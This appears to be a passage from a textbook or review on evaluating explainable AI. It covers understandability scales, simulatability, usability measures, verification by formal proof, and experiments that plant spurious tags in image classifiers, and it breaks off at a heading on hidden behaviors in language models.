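The least direct way to measure understandability is to count the rules, features or words in an explanation and treat a lower number as better, without involving any readers. Counts are easy to make and repeat, and they are reasonable for comparing two versions of the same decision tree. But they don't show whether the reader knows what the parts mean, or whether there are enough parts to be useful. In the experiment on fluent rewriting, the shortest explanations named a single influential word and changed the accuracy of predictions by about one point at most, in either direction. Longer explanations did better, with an average gain of about 14 points from quoting one influential sentence and 17 from quoting three.

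A more direct method is to ask readers whether they understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire on how well people understand the features that explanations refer to, in models that use tables of data. If a bank tells an applicant that her "income" and "character" were too low, she knows what "income" means but can only guess at "character". Respondents rate statements such as "I know what this feature measures" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The questionnaire has eight statements for numerical features, such as debt, and nine for categorical features, such as the stage of a tumor.

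In the study, 1,440 adults in English-speaking countries each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The researchers used half the sample to find which statements about the features went together and the other half to confirm the result. The statements formed two groups. One concerns whether people understand the feature and how it is measured, and the other concerns whether they find it a sensible input for the prediction. Before training a model, a developer could use the scores to favor features that its users will understand.

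This work shows that the statements measure something consistently, but not that people with high scores understand the features. Rossberg and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of perceived understanding rather than objective comprehension. Some statements in the second group also seem closer to approval than to understanding, such as "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." A mortgage applicant may know exactly why a lender wants her postcode and still find it unfair, which would lower her score.

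The scale also doesn't cover whether people know how a change in a feature's value would affect the outcome, which matters to the credit applicant. A focus group argued that people who understand a feature should know this, but neither of the two statements drafted about it is in the final scale. An applicant could give "length of residence" the top score without knowing how another year there would affect the outcome.

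The main weakness of all self-ratings is the illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Speith and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects and found that they systematically overestimated their understanding. Speith and colleagues therefore rule out self-reports as a test of understanding, because a self-report cannot distinguish the feeling of understanding from actual understanding.

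An explanation can strengthen people's feeling that they understand a model while doing little for their ability to predict its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot" (the language model GPT-4). They then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question, with or without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, so measuring confidence alone would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped.

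The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model then applied to the follow-up question. At other times, volunteers relied on a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One volunteer read that mail carriers had been compared with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The study had too few volunteers (28) to measure the effect precisely, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is large.

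### Simulatability

Prediction tasks like this one measure simulatability, which is how well a person who has an explanation can predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a radiologist expects the knee model to report arthritis because of the tag, and it does, the radiologist has predicted well even if the knee is healthy. Judging whether the output is correct is a separate skill, discussed later.

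A reader may predict well without any help, so researchers usually measure the gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose that radiologists predict whether the knee model will report arthritis in each of 100 X-rays. Without heatmaps they are right about 70, and with heatmaps about 79. The gain is

0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09,

or nine percentage points. An accuracy of 79% sounds impressive on its own, but the radiologists could manage most of it without the heatmaps. A negative gain would mean that the heatmaps had misled them.

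When the starting accuracy is high, there is little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. For the radiologists this gives

0.09 / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30,

so the heatmaps removed 30% of their errors. For a second model on which accuracy rose from 90% to 93%, the plain gain would be only three points, but the normalized gain would again be 0.30.

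If readers have to predict the output for the same input that the explanation describes, the explanation may reveal the answer. Tests of counterfactual simulatability avoid this by having readers predict the outputs for changed inputs. For example, a radiologist who has seen the heatmap for one X-ray might have to predict the score for the same X-ray without the tag, or for an X-ray of a healthy knee with a tag.

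The result depends on which changes are made to the input. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one feature at a time does not test whether an explanation captures how features combine, and that inserting random words can produce nonsense. If the changes go too far, the test depends on information that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example they take from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

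Prediction is the most direct of these measures, but people can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works. Even a good explanation will also score poorly if the model answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would still have reached a normalized gain of only 0.78.

### The apartment experiments

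*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the classic test of whether simpler, more visible models help people. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and each belonged to one of five groups. Two groups saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and two saw a model with eight. For each model, half the people could see how much each feature contributed to the price, and the other half saw only the prediction. The fifth group had no model.

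Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded price for all but one. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the team presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

Of the four groups, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model made the smallest errors in guessing its predictions, as the team had expected. But people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model made the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no workings.

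Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model deviated from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model. Both groups would have done better, on average, by adopting the predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there were, so its two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by

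2 × $350,000 = $700,000.

People who could see the model's workings could have spotted this, but they corrected the inflated price less than people who could not see them. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

The next three experiments tested possible reasons. The second experiment had 750 participants and prices a tenth as high, and its results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The fourth used 800 people and only the two-feature model. Visible workings again made people worse at correcting mistakes, but this effect largely disappeared when they saw a notice that the apartment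 had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that people probably overlooked the odd apartment because they were focused on the model's numbers. In the first two experiments, people who had just predicted the model's price accurately could also see that inflated price when they made their own estimate. Of the six abilities, the visible two-feature model improved predicting but weakened assessing, which is a good reason not to rely on a single test of understanding.

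The experiments covered one kind of model, one task and laypeople, and the researchers warn that experts or other tasks might give different results. They also point out that the model's visible workings helped them a great deal in designing the misleading apartments, because they could read its numbers and see how much bathrooms added to the predicted price.

### Predicting language models

Language models can explain their answers in words. Mayne and colleagues tested whether these explanations help predict a model's answers to similar cases, using 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, based on a short list of facts, and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a second case that differed in one or two facts. The team tested 7,000 pairs of cases, almost all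 taken from existing datasets so that the differences were realistic.

The explanations helped for all 18 models. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the largest possible gain. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the principle it had cited was easy to understand and implied that it would drive straight on again.

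An explanation may help readers predict a model's answers without teaching them much about that model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, about nine-tenths of the normalized gain remained. Hong and Roth found something similar in their experiment with passages, where the most helpful explanations were the reasoning steps a model wrote before answering. Llama-3-8B's reasoning steps raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers. Much of the benefit apparently came from information about the task that any competent explainer could have supplied.

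*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system in which an AI investigator looks for unexpected responses to prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user had asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first value, then adds the second. For the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the original names, which suggest a range, instead of following the arithmetic.

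Each such edit gives a prediction task with a known answer. The researchers asked an AI agent whether a particular edit would change the behavior, counting the answer as yes if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it had moved the rate by 15 or less. Renaming the parameters moved it by

(26 − 1) / 30 ≈ 83%,

so the correct answer there was yes. One version of the agent saw only the conversation. Other versions could also use one of three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Two of the tools describe activations in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labeled features.

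None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three developers, and optimizing prompts overnight did not change it. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The same kinds of tools have helped agents find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but that is a different kind of test, which a later section covers.

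Karvonen and colleagues caution that the task only stands in for harder cases in which predictions can't be checked, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They add that all three tools read activations, and that methods that examine a model's parameters or circuits might do better. The agents could not intervene on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment. It is also unclear how well any predictor could do, because some effects may be impossible to foresee.

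These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations in the models' own words, on short lists of facts. Karvonen's team instead tested readings of activations, on behavior chosen for being unexpected. Even the edits that had no effect had seemed promising to the investigator. Karvonen's team also trained models to explain their own unexpected behavior. On new cases, those explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, with confident claims that were often wrong. Hong and Roth likewise found that a weaker AI judge gained about twice as much from explanations as a stronger one. How much an explanation helps depends on what its reader could have worked out alone, and this seems to be as true of AI readers as of people.

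### How often researchers test people

AI predictors made it possible to test thousands of cases in these experiments, but they may be poor substitutes for people. In the study with 28 volunteers, the AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The judges also gained an average of 15 to 31 percentage points from explanations, compared with two for the volunteers, though the judges' gains were measured on a wider set of questions and models. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help a person.

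Researchers have rarely tested explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers about explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation method on people.

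The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search did not include "user study" or "participants," and the team never checked the other 18,001 papers by hand. For example, the 2018 abstract of the apartment experiments mentions 3,800 participants but contains none of the phrases the search required. Suh and colleagues respond that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, who examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation with users. One in five is probably the better guide to prominent work on explanation methods, and it is still low for a field that aims to make AI understandable to people.

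Many of the 128 human studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many tested students instead of the doctors or pilots the method was meant for. Studies commonly asked participants, "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

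## When is an explained system usable, and how is that measured?

Usability is how well people can work with a system, and it has a standard definition and several established measures. Asking users "Do you think this is explainable?" doesn't show whether the explanation helps them do their jobs. A radiologist might understand every heatmap and still diagnose no better, or take twice as long.

### What usability means

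The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) gives the usual definition of usability, which is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals "in a specified context of use." Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the results relative to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is how well users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses match their needs and expectations, so it covers eyestrain as well as annoyance.

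One part of usability can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 knee X-rays an hour without heatmaps and diagnoses 17 correctly. With heatmaps, she reads only 15 an hour but gets 14 right. Her accuracy rises from 85% to 93%, but her correct diagnoses per hour fall from 17 to 14. The heatmaps have made her more effective but less efficient, and she may also dislike using them. The hospital has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.

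The definition refers to particular users, goals and settings because ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and "not an attribute of a product," although a product's features contribute to it. The same heatmap viewer might suit a radiologist at a large screen in a quiet room and be almost useless to a surgeon who checks it on a phone between operations. A developer who claims that an explanation method is usable therefore has to say for whom, for what task and where.

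The definition can apply to the whole system or to the explanation alone. The explanation is usable if the radiologist can bring up the heatmap quickly and read it correctly. The system is usable if she can diagnose knees well with it. A good heatmap viewer doesn't guarantee that, and she may not need an explanation to do it. Usefulness is different because it depends on whether the goal is worth reaching. If the hospital gives every patient with knee pain the same treatment whatever the score, the radiologist could work quickly, accurately and happily with the system even though nobody needs it.

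### Questionnaires, clocks and error counts

The best-known usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable, for example that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavorable, for example that it was unnecessarily complex. To calculate the score, a researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered rating, subtracts each even-numbered rating from 5, adds the ten results and multiplies by 2.5. Suppose that a radiologist gives the favorable statements 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4, and the unfavorable ones 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2. Her score is

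[(3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 3) + (3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3)] × 2.5 = 30 × 2.5 = 75

on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the ten statements mentions explanations or the correctness of the system's output, so a knee model that relies on metal tags could easily score 75.

Andreas Holzinger and colleagues designed the System Causability Scale, published in 2020, for explanations. They based it on the ISO definition, but the goal is for the user to understand what caused the AI's output. Users again rate ten statements from 1 to 5, such as whether they could change the level of detail and whether the explanations arrived in time. All ten statements are worded favorably, so the researcher adds the ratings and divides by 50. A user who answers 4 throughout gives a score of 40/50 = 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.2. The scale leaves out faithfulness, which users usually cannot judge from the screen, so a false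 heatmap that highlights the joint might well score higher than a true one that highlights the tag.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed a shorter questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in 2018. Users rate, among other things, whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, and whether they understand how the AI works. Researchers use the scale widely, but according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nobody has validated it psychometrically, that is, shown with statistical tests that it measures what it is supposed to.

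Baer and colleagues used five of its statements in an experiment with 200 people, who had to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of a quantity over time. Each graph had a highlighted stretch meant to show what the AI had relied on. The highlighting was exact for some participants, but for others it overlapped with the true stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Average accuracy was 69% with exact highlighting and 52.5% with the worst, where guessing would give 50%. Yet 37% of the people with the worst highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with exact highlighting. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most). The correlation with accuracy was somewhat stronger among people with exact highlighting and mostly close to zero among the rest. The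 ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were faulty, which is when developers most need to be alerted to a problem.

Researchers can also measure effectiveness and efficiency directly, by counting errors and timing the work. This requires tasks with known answers, and the results still need interpretation. A radiologist who gets faster may have learned to read heatmaps well or may have stopped looking at them. A single error rate also combines the cases in which she followed bad advice with those in which she rejected good advice.

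### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

Two older sets of experiments are the usual evidence that satisfaction and performance can come apart. In the first, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, studied the short texts that accompany product recommendations. In one experiment, 47 university staff and students read descriptions of digital cameras. One group always saw the price, brand and type. Another group saw personalized descriptions, with the three features that each person had said mattered most to them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like the camera, read customer and expert reviews of it on Amazon, and then rated it again. A good description should leave the reviews little to correct, so the researchers measured

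error = |rating before the reviews − rating after the reviews|.

Someone who went from 6 to 4 would have an error of 2. Without the absolute value, overrating one camera by 2 and underrating another by 2 would average to an error of zero.

People liked the personalized descriptions better, rating them 3.27 out of 7 compared with 2.38 for the fixed ones. But their average error was higher with personalized descriptions, at 1.88 compared with 1.14. Both differences were statistically significant. Two earlier experiments with films showed the same pattern, though the differences in error were too small to be significant.

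The fixed camera descriptions may have done better partly because people skipped the cameras they found hardest to judge. Participants could decline to rate a camera if they had too little to go on, and they did so for about 17% of cameras with fixed descriptions but under 2% with personalized ones. Reading reviews, as participants did, is also a poor substitute for using a camera. When Tintarev and Masthoff had 48 people watch short films instead, the pattern disappeared. Personalized descriptions scored slightly lower than fixed ones for satisfaction (3.21 against 3.51) and had a similar error (1.69 against 1.78). Participants' comments suggest one reason is that the personalized texts often named actors or directors they had not heard of.

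The least popular explanation in the film experiment stated only whether the film was in the top 50 short films on IMDb. It had the smallest error, 1.09, but people who saw it declined to rate the film 29% of the time. When they did rate it, they often chose the middle of the scale, where the largest possible error is 3 rather than 6. Together, the four experiments do not establish a general trade-off between pleasing people and informing them. But personalization did not make people's judgments significantly more accurate in any of them, even where people liked it more.

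Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a clearer conflict. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave recommendations with two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized.

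In the first experiment, 183 people only had to predict the AI's answer, the kind of task researchers use to measure understanding. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of the 65 who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendations were wrong, people made the right decision 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% with photographs. When the recommendations were right, people did about equally well with ingredients (81%) and photographs (78%).

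Overall accuracy almost hides this difference. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the figures work out as

photographs: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.74,

ingredients: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 ≈ 0.73.

People's preferences in the real task would have led a designer to choose the ingredients, and the prediction task would have shown no difference in performance. Neither measure would have revealed that the ingredients made people more likely to accept wrong advice, a problem discussed in a later section.

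The likely reason is that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but can ignore it when making their own decision. Buçinca and colleagues found further evidence for this by accident. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. When the team repeated both online experiments, the main results were the same.

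Both studies are dated, since the product descriptions came from fixed templates and the AI that judged meals was not a real model. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, using a model trained on loan applications to a Dutch bank. They asked 179 people, many of them students, to decide on four applications, two of which the model had got wrong. Participants saw the model's prediction, made a decision, read an explanation and then decided again. Depending on the group, the explanation listed the most important features, gave an if-then rule or presented a counterfactual.

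Participants were most satisfied with the rules, rating them 3.80 out of 5 on average if they believed the model was 96% accurate and 3.61 if they believed it was 63% accurate. They were least satisfied with counterfactuals, at 3.41 and 3.19. Yet only counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, by an average of 0.31 correct decisions out of four. Most of the improvement came from people who believed the model was inaccurate, perhaps because they read the explanations more critically. Chae and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier decisions and did not test whether one style improved decisions more than another. The study is therefore better evidence that a popular explanation can fail to help than that counterfactuals are the best kind.

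An explanation with no useful content may still satisfy people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which only looked like explanations, and found no significant difference in satisfaction. The paper concludes that quality makes no difference to satisfaction as long as an explanation seems relevant to the task. The experiment could have missed a small difference, so this conclusion goes somewhat beyond the result.

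A usability test should still measure satisfaction, because hospital staff who dislike a system may stop using it even if their diagnoses with it would have been accurate. But the hospital cannot use satisfaction ratings as a substitute for measuring diagnostic accuracy.

### Explainability as a software requirement

Requirements engineers, who work out what software has to do and how well, treat explainability as a quality of a system, like speed or security. In 2021 Larissa Chazette, Wasja Brunotte and Timo Speith used a literature review and expert workshops to catalog how explainability affects other qualities. It can raise or lower some of them, including usability. Explanations can make a system easier and quicker to use, but they can also overwhelm users with information and spoil the interface design.

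ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems, lists transparency under usability. This at least reminds developers to consider what users need to know. But a team could provide all the required information without making the system more usable under ISO 9241-11, which defines usability by what happens when people use the system.

The most obvious drawback of an explanation is the time it takes to read. A radiologist who reads 60 knee X-rays a day and spends 20 extra seconds on each heatmap loses 20 minutes a day. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. People were slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables or contained more separate concepts.

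Explanations can also interfere with using a system. In the experiment with placebic explanations, the rest of the screen blurred for a while whenever the AI agent explained something. The researchers had trouble showing the expected differences between people who received explanations and those who did not, and suggested giving the groups a more similar experience in future. A hospital that tests a system with and without heatmaps could have the same problem, because a poor result might come from the heatmaps themselves or from the way they cover the X-ray.

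A requirement that "the system shall explain its outputs" doesn't account for these drawbacks. A better requirement might be that radiologists catch at least 80% of the model's wrong scores in a test set while spending no more than 15 extra seconds per image. The team can test this, and can choose whichever meets it best, whether that is a heatmap, a written warning or no explanation at all. Showing explanations only on request would save time on routine cases, but a busy radiologist might then never open one, even for the patient whose score came from the tag.

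### Minutes with an image, weeks with a model

The right balance depends on what the user is trying to do. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers, recruited as people with investing experience, to rate twelve qualities of an explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) in different contexts of use. They used "context" more narrowly than ISO does, to mean a purpose such as improving a model, learning about a subject or auditing. Two of the contexts roughly match the situations of the radiologist, who has a few minutes for each image, and an auditor, who has several weeks to examine the knee model.

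| Quality of the explanation | Making a decision with AI support | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Complete | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Completeness shows the largest difference, almost a full point. The auditor has to find faults that may affect only some patients, so an explanation that covers only part of the model could miss the tag. She also has time to learn a difficult notation. The radiologist has to decide about one knee, and a full account of the model would mostly delay her. Liao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people deciding under time pressure wanted fewer distractions and less information about a model's overall behavior.

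The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and some of them fit poorly with the experiments. Participants rated brevity lowest of the twelve qualities for decisions (3.09), although long explanations slow people down. The investors also valued personalization more than the experts did (3.88 against 3.14 across all contexts), but Tintarev and Masthoff found no sign that it improved people's judgments. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between five applications, including medical diagnosis, but with only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference that matters to radiologists.

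The survey is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the results. For the radiologist, a hospital could measure diagnostic errors and time per image during a normal working day, including some images on which the model is wrong. For the auditor, it could plant several known faults in a model and count how many she finds in the time available. Heatmaps might do very well in the auditor's test, while the radiologist would probably do better with a one-line warning that a score is unreliable.

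## Can explanations show whether a system does what it should?

Researchers have run tests much like the one suggested for the auditor. They planted faults in image classifiers and language models and checked whether explanations helped people or AI agents find the faults. These tests are easy to score because the researchers know what the model should not be doing. With an ordinary model, someone has to decide that before anyone can look for faults.

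### What the system is supposed to do

Verification checks a system against its stated requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Suppose a payroll program is required to deduct 20% from every salary. An engineer can verify it by checking, for example, that it deducts 400 euros from a salary of 2,000. If the law has since raised the rate to 22%, the program still passes verification but fails validation.

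The knee model never had a requirement as clear as that. Its developers gave it labeled images and a target, say, 90% agreement with radiologists on the test images. The model meets the target because the test images have tags too. It therefore passes verification but fails validation, because the hospital needs a diagnosis that depends on the knee. If someone had specified beforehand that nothing outside the joint may affect the score, the model would have failed verification.

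Preece and colleagues associate verification with methods that reveal a model's inner workings, and validation with post hoc explanations of what it does. This division seems too strict, since the engineer can show that the model breaks the rule about the joint just by hiding the tag and watching the score. Their idea of the "unknown known" is more useful. It refers to something outside a system's scope that other people know about, such as a skew in the training data. Preece and colleagues expect validation to reveal such things. The metal tag is a good example, because every technician at the hospital knows about it.

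Writing the requirement is the hard part. No one can define arthritis in terms of pixels, and if someone could, there would be little need to train a model. In 2018 Preece and colleagues called it an open question how to specify formally what a neural network should do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for reverse-engineering neural networks, still describes those methods as supporting verification and control, and leaves specifying the desired behavior to other lines of research. Even a perfect explanation of the knee model would only describe what the model does, and a person would still have to judge whether that was acceptable.

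### Three ways to check the knee model

The engineer can test the model on data, inspect explanations of its outputs, or prove something about it.

Testing gives a precise answer to a narrow question. If the model were wrong on 1% of images, the chance of it getting 300 randomly chosen images right would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so a perfect result on 300 images is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But it is evidence only about images from the same source. If the 300 images come from the hospital with the tags, the result says little about any other hospital. Images from a second hospital would probably reveal that something is wrong, though not what. To find out what, the engineer could paste the tag onto X-rays of healthy knees and count how many the model now calls arthritic, but she would have to suspect the tag first.

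Inspecting explanations might lead her to suspect this if she notices the same bright patch in many heatmaps. To do so, she needs images that contain the tag, explanations that accurately reflect the model, and enough medical knowledge to recognize a wrong reason. Preece and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias. An engineer who sees a heatmap highlight the joint may stop checking the model unless she also sees cases that could prove her wrong.

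A formal proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. It typically establishes a statement of the form

for every input x in a set S, the output f(x) has property P.

Take a bank that scores loan applicants by the formula

score = 2 × income − debt,

with both amounts in thousands of euros. The bank requires that, for the same debt, a higher income never lowers the score. Let a and b be any two incomes, with b at least as large as a, and let d be any debt. The difference between the scores is

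(2b − d) − (2a − d) = 2(b − a) ≥ 0.

The debt cancels out, so the rule holds for every pair of applicants with equal debts. It can fail when their debts differ. For example, if an applicant's income rises by 1 and her debt rises by 3, her score falls by 1.

Neural networks are harder because their formulas bend. Many are built from terms like max(0, z), which stay at zero until z becomes positive and then rise. Suppose that the bank's formula had one such term:

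score = 2 × income − debt − 3 × max(0, income − 50).

Above an income of 50, each extra thousand adds 2 points and removes 3, so the score falls by 1. The bank can check the rule with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Given the formula, the solver searches for two incomes that break the rule. With no debt, it might return 50, which scores 100, and 60, which scores 120 − 30 = 90. If the solver instead establishes that no such pair exists, the rule is proved.

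Such a proof does not need an explanation that anyone understands. The proof for the first formula is short enough to serve as an explanation. For a network with thousands of bends, the solver's record may be far too long to read, but the guarantee is just as good. The proof shows only that the system follows the rule, not that income deserves twice the weight of debt or that applicants with high scores repay their loans.

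For the knee model, the engineer might try to prove that no change to the edge pixels of any of 1,000 stored X-rays moves the probability by more than 0.05. The model would fail, and the solver could return an altered edge that moves the probability by more than that. If a model passed, no tag at the edge of those images could move its probability by more than 0.05, including kinds of tag no one had thought of. The model could still rely on a misleading clue inside the joint, or have a problem with the next patient's X-ray.

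### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) start from a nearly identical case, with an engineer who doesn't know about the tag. They built models with this kind of fault, for example by taking X-rays of children's hands, from which a model had to estimate the stage of bone growth, and pasting a hospital's tag onto every image from the youngest category. In other versions they added vertical stripes or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

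To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the tag, they took images without it that the model had placed in some other category, and added the tag. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then moves to the tag's category. If 180 of 200 images of older children's hands move to the youngest category, the score is

180 / 200 = 0.90.

The team counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1. They then compared the explanations of faulty and sound models, using three measures:

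- **Known signal:** how closely a faulty model's explanation of a tagged image matches an ideal one that highlights only the tag.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the explanations of faulty and sound models are for images without the tag. If they are very similar, an engineer who has only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the explanations of faulty and sound models are for tagged images. If they are very similar, a sound model may look faulty.

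The team tested four ways of producing heatmaps, all based on how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. They measured similarity on a scale where identical images score 1. On knee X-rays, the faulty models' heatmaps scored 0.47 to 0.76 against the ideal heatmap. The sound models' heatmaps scored almost as high, at 0.41 to 0.63, even though these models ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag light up therefore could not tell whether the model used it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

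The evidence on images without the tag is less clear. For three of the four methods, the knee heatmaps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.35, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. So the heatmaps differed, but an engineer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. The study also left out the simpler method of hiding each patch in turn. That method might raise fewer false alarms, since hiding a tag should barely change the score of a model that ignores it.

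Next, 200 people examined models that classified dog breeds and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using them. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw only the predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or a concept-based explanation, which measures how much the output depends on a human-defined concept, such as stripes. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on a false signal. The table gives the median ratings.

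| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In this study, explanations could help participants confirm a suspected fault but did little to make them suspect one. Participants rejected the faulty models only when they had both a warning and concept-based explanations, and only when the fault was visible. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating for faulty models from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests doubt rather than rejection. The influential training images lowered the rating of sound models by just as much. Concept-based explanations can measure the effect of a concept such as stripes only after somebody thinks to test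 for it.

### Hidden behaviors in language models

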